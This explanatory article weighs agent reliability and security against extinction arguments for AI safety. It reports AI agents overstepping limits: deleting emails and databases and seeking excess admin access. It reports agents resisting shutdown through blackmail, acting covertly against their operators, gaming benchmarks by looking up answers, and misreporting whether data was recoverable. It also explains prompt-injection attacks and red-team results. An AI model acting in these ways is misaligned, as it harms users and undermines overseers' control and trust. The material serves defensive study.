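# Agent reliability and security as an alternative to existential-risk arguments for AI safety

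## What the dispute is about

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending email or changing files, to complete a task. A person still has to decide what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent may already have acted on it. Engineers try to make agents safer by measuring how reliably they behave, defending them against hijacking, limiting what they can access and monitoring what they do. Some people who support this work believe that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Others support it but think that belief is mistaken or makes for bad policy. The two camps disagree about whether the case for agent safety needs the extinction argument, and whether leaving that argument out omits something important.

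### One agent, three worries

A company might connect an agent to its email and shared files so that it can answer customers, find contracts and clear out old messages. The model by itself only produces text, and the software around it lets it act. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them.

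A reliability engineer would want to know whether an agent that handled a small inbox correctly last week will do the same with a full one next week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions the designers had in mind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure, and limits on how bad a failure gets. An agent can fall short on any of these without being attacked. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails while she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to shut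 it down. In posts that appear in the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she wrote that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.

A security engineer would start from the fact that anyone can send the company an email, and the agent will read it. Security here means resilience to technical interference. The kind of interference specific to such systems is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a stranger's email could extract company data without the employee clicking on anything. According to *Compositional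 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and reported no known use of it against customers, so the case is evidence only of what attackers could have done.

An existential-risk researcher would ask why the same agent acted as it did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict with its operator and pursued its own goal anyway. The researchers placed current models in simulated workplaces with company files and message channels. In one run, an agent working for a startup founder found signs of fraud and, after the founder told it to stop acting, wrote to his investors to warn them. The agent disobeyed its operator, even if many readers will side with it. In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, set in a fictional AI lab, Gemini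 3.1 Pro secretly altered work it had objected to. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs between them. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario against some of the models, so these counts show that the behavior recurs but are weak evidence of how often it would occur in a real office. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

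This researcher is looking for misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. People use the term loosely. Yue joked that alignment researchers are not "immune to misalignment", though on her own account the agent had lost her instruction, which a reliability engineer would call a fault. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 tests, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut this sharply in its Claude models. In the paper's experiments, training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas brought the rate on such tests to about zero. Training on close copies of the test also improved the test score but did not improve the model's behavior on separate audits, which is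 a reason to be careful with any single good result.

The three specialists would use many of the same safeguards. Permissioning means deciding which data and tools an agent may use, which actions it may take, and which of these need approval. It usually follows least privilege, the security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Engineers often add a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Oversight means having people or other systems monitor, review and approve an agent's actions.

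An incident at the car-rental software firm PocketOS shows why reliability and security problems are hard to separate. According to the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment hit a credential problem, tried to fix it, and deleted the company's live database. The agent made an ordinary mistake in guessing that the deletion would affect only the test copy, but its access was broad enough for that mistake to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and then gave deletions made by software the same 48-hour undo window that its human customers already had.

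### The extinction argument

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system, meaning one with the wrong aims, might still stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can happen actively, when systems undermine oversight, or passively, when people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The extinction argument mostly concerns the active form. Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale of loss of control by Charlotte Stix and others. It runs from "deviation", where the harm is small and people can easily interrupt it, through a "bounded" form, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, to a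 "strict" form, where they can't. Only the far end of that scale comes near existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

According to the existential-risk argument, developers are trying to build systems that plan and act better than people at most important work, and they may succeed. Training rewards behavior, so a system can earn the reward while learning an aim its developers didn't intend, and the difference may show only in new situations. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and resist correction. If it can tell when people are testing it, it can behave well until correction no longer works. Meanwhile, competition pushes companies, governments and armies to give such systems more authority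 and cut back on slow human checks. At some point people try to stop the systems and fail. By then the systems can block any further attempt, so the result is permanent, either extinction or a future in which people no longer decide anything important.

Prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, hold this view. They warned with others in 2024 that humanity could "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", as quoted by Timothy B. Lee (2025) in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. But experts disagree. Some of those whose work Bengio and colleagues review for the *International AI Safety Report* find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require systems able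 to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems were not capable enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that judgment, citing them, but notes that evidence of such abilities is growing. The judgment predates July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

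The direct evidence is thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that the argument relies on, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its findings would carry over to real deployments, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be too risky for responsible researchers to run. If they are right, the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real. Skeptics can then fairly complain that they are being asked to accept a claim nobody can properly test, and believers can fairly answer that waiting for proof is the wrong rule here.

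### Who the skeptics are

In this dispute, a skeptic is someone who rejects or doubts the argument that AI is likely to cause extinction, whatever they think of AI's abilities. The label covers people with little in common, so it helps to ask which part of the argument each one denies.

Capability skeptics deny that the systems are, or soon will be, good enough. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls them extremely brittle and says the evidence of a path to general intelligence is flimsy. Cole Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, writes of "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more conceptual claim that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exist or soon will.

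The case for doubting AI's abilities has weakened a lot. By late 2026 the remark about math is wrong, and agents carry out long technical tasks that capability skeptics had treated as far off. Bender's claim survives because it is about what a term refers to, which no result in mathematics can refute, but it does not help a company predict what its agent will do with the shared files. A narrower doubt about ability has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. "Brittle" may therefore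 still be a fair word for many agents, but brittleness is a poor reason to relax about them, because reliability engineers worry about agents that are both capable and brittle.

Takeover skeptics accept that progress is rapid but deny that correction will fail. Lee argues that people have always delegated work to others who might have their own aims, and have developed ways to supervise them. He thinks some of these work better on agents than on employees, because a company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only what that task needs. He doesn't dismiss the studies of scheming models, but he thinks organizations already know how to limit the damage a self-interested decision-maker can do. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on institutions, whose pace of change they expect to limit AI's effects, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from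 harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the fullest statement of the view that ordinary engineering and institutions are enough. Near the end of his essay, Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. One of his readers replied that his argument depends on that disbelief, since a sandbox can hold an agent only if the agent isn't good enough to break out. The reply seems to identify where the two sides disagree, though it doesn't settle who is correct.

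Policy skeptics object to basing rules on the risk of extinction, and some would object even if they thought extinction possible. Salvaggio also objects on policy grounds, arguing that framing AI as an existential risk leads to needlessly complicated regulation based on speculation and draws attention away from the companies' power. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Better models do not refute these claims, because they are about politics. But the claims depend on the probability of extinction more than their holders tend to admit, since a complaint about clumsy regulation would not count for much if that probability were one in five.

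With the doubt about ability so much weaker, the takeover and policy grounds now carry most of the skeptical case.

### What "substitute" can mean

People who propose reliability and security as an alternative to existential-risk arguments may mean any of three substitutions, and they do not always say which.

People who offer reliability and security as an alternative may mean a different reason for doing the same work. A columnist in ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* writes that AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm", because unreliability, access and weak oversight can be enough. On this view, a company should keep its AI agent out of the payroll files whether it fears a mistake, data theft or a scheming model, since the same restriction protects against all three. The reason can still affect how far the work goes. A firm protecting customer data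 can sensibly stop when the next safeguard costs more than the loss it would prevent. Someone who thinks an existential catastrophe is possible will stop much later, and will also ask whether the restriction holds against an agent that is trying to get around it.

The reliability and extinction arguments may call for different work. Rabanser and colleagues say that they measure neither resistance to deliberate attacks nor value alignment, so an agent could score perfectly on their measures and still have aims its developers did not intend. If the extinction argument is sound, a laboratory that moved its staff from studying hidden aims to raising reliability scores would lose useful work. There is also a trade-off in the other direction. Uuk and colleagues take loss of control seriously, but they advise regulators not to divert limited resources from risks with stronger evidence.

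Or they may mean only that the problem should be described differently in public, while the work and the private motives stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the phrase "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" in its subtitle and includes a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. NIST lists models that "pursue misaligned objectives" alongside prompt injection among the security risks of agents, so an official security document already covers part of what worries existential-risk researchers without mentioning extinction. Some skeptics dislike this arrangement. Salvaggio complains that words like "safety" and "responsibility" create a temporary overlap between people with incompatible worldviews, and he thinks believers in artificial general intelligence shaped the shared vocabulary in the first place.

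Two questions remain. The first is whether skeptics can support agent safety without the extinction argument, on grounds strong enough to justify safeguards that cost money and slow agents down. The second is whether their support would leave some research undone or mean that officials stop hearing some warnings. Giving a different reason for the same work might do no harm, but changing which work gets done could do serious harm if the extinction argument is right. Describing the work differently could bring in allies who would never have signed a statement about extinction, but it could also lead a government to believe that a company with good access controls has dealt with the whole problem.

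## How agent reliability is measured, and how agents score

Skeptics who want a case for agent safety that does not rest on extinction need evidence that ordinary failures are common or costly enough to justify paying for safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues open their study of agent reliability with examples of such failures. In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions that forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter post, adds that the Replit agent then gave false information about whether the data was recoverable. A reliability engineer can record the false answer as a second failure without deciding whether the agent lied.

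Incident reports don't give a failure rate, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established engineering methods apply to AI, notes that operators rarely record how much work their systems did, so there is no number of attempts to divide the failures by. The review therefore uses incident reports to classify causes, but not to calculate rates. Measuring a rate takes repeated tests under controlled conditions.

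### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can apply that definition to agents yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Users can ask it for almost anything, and the websites and software around it keep changing. The researchers instead compared safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control, and found four concerns that recur under different names. They developed twelve metrics based on these concerns, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

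| Dimension | Precedent in an older field | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software must run deterministically | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same cost and time |
| Robustness | Aircraft sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration | Accuracy with failing tools; with changed data formats; with reworded instructions |
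| Predictability | Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours | Compliance; harm severity |

Outcome consistency is the easiest measure to calculate by hand. The researchers run each task several times, take *p* as the share of runs that succeed, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

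Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest. Every *p* is 1 or 0, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 1. A second agent solves each task 60% of the time, so its accuracy is higher, but its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Many companies would do better with the first agent, because staff can learn which half of the work to keep for themselves. If the second agent's runs are independent, it has only about an 8% chance of solving a given task five times in a row.

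An agent can be consistent and still perform badly, because failing the same tasks on every run counts as consistency. The weakest agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of assistant tasks, has an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84, and none of the other 14 agents has a higher consistency.

An agent that rarely succeeds can similarly score high on robustness, because each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

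After each task, the agent estimates how likely it is that it succeeded, and the predictability metrics compare this confidence with the actual result. An agent is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But if an agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, it is well calibrated and its confidence still doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. This score is not entirely independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that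 always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

### How a high safety score can hide severe harm

Compliance is the share of tasks on which an agent breaks none of the rules set for it, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. The harm score covers only the tasks on which it does break a rule. A language model acting as judge rates the worst violation on each of those tasks as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the harm score is one minus the average weight. Despite the name, a higher harm score is better. The overall safety score is

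1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm score),

which is one minus the chance of a violation times its average severity.

An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of its tasks, always in a minor way, has a compliance of 0.96, a harm score of 0.75, and a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of its tasks, but permanently destroys data each time, has a compliance of 0.99, a harm score of 0, and a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The safety scores are the same, but at a thousand tasks a day the first agent commits about 40 minor violations and the second permanently destroys data about ten times.

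Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Instead, they treat any fall in the safety metrics as a hard constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal that borrows their metrics, rejects composite scores altogether. A firm would instead set a minimum acceptable result for its measures before running any tests.

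The severity scale also caps the weight of any harm at 1. Its top class includes destructive operations, data loss and system compromise. This cap is reasonable for airline bookings, but it means the score can't represent much larger harms.

### What the Princeton tests found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles bookings, refunds and cancellations for a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26.

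The protocol called for five runs of each task. The team also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. GPT-4o also judged rule violations, and the researchers list its reliability among their concerns. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. They note that this may overestimate agents' reliability in practice, because the best accuracy can require some randomness.

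Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed weak. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several lost accuracy when someone reworded the request, especially on GAIA.

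Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the final scores. The formula in the first version of the paper gave a consistency of zero to any task without a unanimous result, and the final scores correct this. The table below compares four models on the 26 airline tasks. Its data come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from its *Provider* page for Google.

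| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Compliance | Harm score | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

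Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy nearly quadrupled and outcome consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.83. That modest rise in consistency is based on very few tasks. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests that these scores come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five. If so, results varied between runs on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2, five for GPT-5.5 and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because each model differs from the next by only one task, the order of neighboring models could easily be due to chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes statistics for this problem that separate variation between runs of a task from variation between tasks.

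It is also debatable whether the overall gains are small. The overall score on these tasks rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, less than five months later, which closes about two-fifths of the gap to a perfect score. But most of the rise came from predictability, which the researchers measure only by the Brier score, and that score tends to improve with accuracy anyway. On GAIA, however, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a consistency of only 0.61, and the team found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. On balance, "small" seems fair for the gains in consistency and a little harsh for the rest.

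GPT-5.5 is also a real example of a model with a high safety score despite a serious violation. Its safety score is 0.96, but its harm score of 0.40 means that its violations had an average weight of 0.6. A medium violation weighs 0.5, so at least one must have been in the most severe class. If the researchers had averaged safety in with the other dimensions, the model's overall score would have risen from 0.89 to 0.90.

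Tests of this size also can't show that severe failures are rare. If an agent had no severe failures in all 825 planned runs on GAIA, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 275, at 95% confidence and assuming the runs are independent. A company that gave such an agent a thousand tasks a day could not rule out three or four severe failures daily. Aviation's target of one in a billion flight hours is far too low to verify this way.

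### Later models

The most recent models with Princeton scores are from May 2026. Tests of newer models mostly measure consistency by comparing how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds on all of several attempts.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. In their August results, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, and all 20 times on 17.6% of tasks. These drops are steep, as Li and colleagues say, but Opus 5 was also fairly consistent. An agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so Opus 5 must be reliable on close to half the tasks. Kimi K3's average success rate is not far below that of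 Opus 5, but it would be a much worse choice for unattended work. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, so a company that watched only for error messages would miss them.

In September, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% success rate on audit tasks when given one attempt, and 44% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 44% to 13%. But Astra was very consistent at operating a desktop computer in *cua-speedrun* (2026), from the same month. It fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, an outcome consistency of 0.97 by the Princeton formula. A company therefore can't infer an agent's consistency from the model alone and has to test the agent on the company's own work.

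The newest models are still unreliable on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models in November on 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar software projects. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The researchers chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the result is little evidence of how reliable the models are at routine coding.

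Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so measuring reliability separately is a waste of effort. They accept this only for an agent that never fails, which is trivially consistent. Astra's desktop results suggest that agents are getting close to that point in some kinds of work, but the audit and business results suggest that they aren't in a lot of commercially important work.

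Unreliability matters more when no person checks an agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into live use, much as aircraft must be certified before entering service. This gives organizations a reason to pay for safeguards or delay a launch even if they are skeptical that AI could cause extinction.

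### What a reliable agent can still do

Pan and colleagues take a wider view of reliability than the Princeton team, considering the whole deployed system, including its permissions and the people overseeing it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues also hold that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will meet, and evidence for the exact system in use. When a company changes the model, instructions or tools, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

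Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's loop of planning and acting, its conduct, and the networks and governance around it. Conduct failures include unauthorized actions, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. The scheme includes recent cases of agents getting out of their test environments, so this version of reliability engineering already covers some of what existential-risk researchers fear. But Pan and colleagues judge conduct by an agent's observable behavior. They advise spelling out an agent's work as one would for a junior operator and giving it no more authority than an untrusted piece of software. That could limit the damage from an agent with bad aims, though it would not reveal the aims.

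The Princeton study covers less, since it leaves out value alignment and deliberate attacks. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to an official request for information, stresses that agents fail "even without adversaries". This is a strong point for anyone who doubts the extinction argument, because it makes agent safety worth funding even if no agent ever schemes or is attacked.

Their own tests also show how a good score can mislead. While auditing their software, the researchers found many cases of agents looking up GAIA's answers online. This is a form of reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. An agent that looked up the answers on every run would appear both accurate and perfectly consistent. Before publishing the final scores, the team blocked the routes to the answers that it had found.

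Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that even an honestly earned score does not rule out misaligned goals. If anything, consistency would make a misaligned agent more dangerous, since it would pursue the wrong goal dependably. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. They consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and want companies to keep human oversight, sandboxed testing and monitoring however well an agent scores.

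## Prompt injection, permissions and human approval

The Princeton researchers measured how agents fail when nobody is attacking them. An agent that reads email, web pages or shared files will also encounter text written to make it fail. This gives skeptics a second reason to pay for safeguards, and it requires no view about what an AI system wants, because the harmful intent is the human attacker's.

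### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened as a single stream of text, and predicts what comes next. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a job applicant's CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that line and the recruiter's instruction as the same kind of input, and may follow either.

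The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks the comparison is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can fix SQL injection at its root by making the database treat everything in a given field as data. A language model has no such setting, so David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He advises organizations to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

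His argument shows that a model alone can't guarantee that attacks will fail, but successful attacks could still be rare. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, says in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, part of Schmidt Sciences' 2025 report, that models have become "quite a bit better" at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". The best models have improved since then, but how much depends heavily on the test.

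### One email, and where each defense acts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to send the last month's internal messages to an outside address. An employee then asks an AI agent to summarize the inbox. If the attack works, the agent collects the messages and sends them out as though the employee had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

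A company has several chances to stop this.

| What happens | Defense that acts here | What the defense assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the model's input | A filter removes or flags suspicious text | The filter recognizes attacks that are new to it |
| The model chooses its next step | Training to ignore instructions found in data | The training carries over to new wordings |
| The model chooses its next step | A design that hides the email from the model that plans | The agent can plan the task without reading the email |
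| The agent looks for the internal messages | Least privilege: it has no access to them | Somebody knew in advance what the task requires |
| The agent tries to send the messages | A person or a second model reviews the action | The reviewer notices that something is wrong |
| The messages leave the company's network | A sandbox blocks unapproved destinations | The agent can work without open network access |

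Filters and training make the email less likely to fool the agent. David C puts more weight on the other defenses, which limit what a fooled agent can do. He tells designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain the agent with ordinary software rules that don't depend on a model's judgment. He also recommends detailed logs, since attackers usually have to refine their attacks and the failed attempts leave traces.

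### Training and filters

Developers train models to give less authority to instructions that appear in emails, files and web pages. They can also change what the model receives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that delete suspicious instructions, markings that show which text came from outside, and prompts that repeat the user's request after the outside text. Developers can often add these to an existing agent without redesigning it. But the methods generally rely on learned behavior, so they offer no firm guarantee. Attackers have defeated many published defenses by adapting to them.

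Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate a failing grade in web security. If an attacker tries 50 versions of an email and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the September 2026 system card shows how much this matters. It includes two quite different tests. The first is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It has 1,804 attacks that worked on a range of models in public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. The second uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each scenario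 against newer models. Anthropic ran the Shade test with and without its "probes", filters that scan what the agent reads.

| Model | Benchmark: attack succeeds in 1 attempt | Benchmark: within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts, no probes | Shade: successful attempts, with probes | Shade: scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
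| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does best on the benchmark, but Opus 5 does much better than the other two models against Shade. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model. The probes help a lot, but Shade still succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in almost half of the scenarios.

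The successful attacks were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If Fable 5.1's rate of 2.05% applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40. But in 22 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. Some situations are evidently much weaker than the average, and a company can't tell from the average whether its own deployment is one of them. Anthropic describes the Shade test as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker would not know the target so well and might be noticed after repeated attempts. That seems fair for a single company's inbox, but it is less reassuring for a popular product, which attackers can buy and practice on.

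Other developers' models did worse on the benchmark. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, because the attacks are often tailored to them. Success rates also vary with the type of work. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February, showed a far wider gap. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts worked. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

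OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, calls the model "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no attack success rate. Resistance is clearly improving, but a company still can't safely give a model unsupervised access to both strangers' email and company secrets, because the model may not always recognize injected instructions.

### Taking away access

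Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick such an agent into handing over the private data. He advises people who assemble their own agents to leave out at least one of the three.

The email assistant has all of them. It needs to read strangers' mail to serve new customers, and it needs the company's records to answer their questions. The ability to send is probably the easiest to give up. The assistant would then draft replies for an employee to send, though this would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Removing the send button isn't enough to close the way out, because many ordinary web functions can also carry data. Still, closing the way out works in practice. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers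 found this kind of hole, and the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route out.

The rule is meant to prevent data theft and does not prevent other harms. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything could still delete the user's inbox by following instructions in a stranger's email.

Least privilege covers those harms too, since an agent without permission to delete can't be persuaded to delete anything. David C repeats a simple version of the rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the company's messages, because the stranger isn't allowed to. Agents don't follow this rule on their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes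 an internal incident in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

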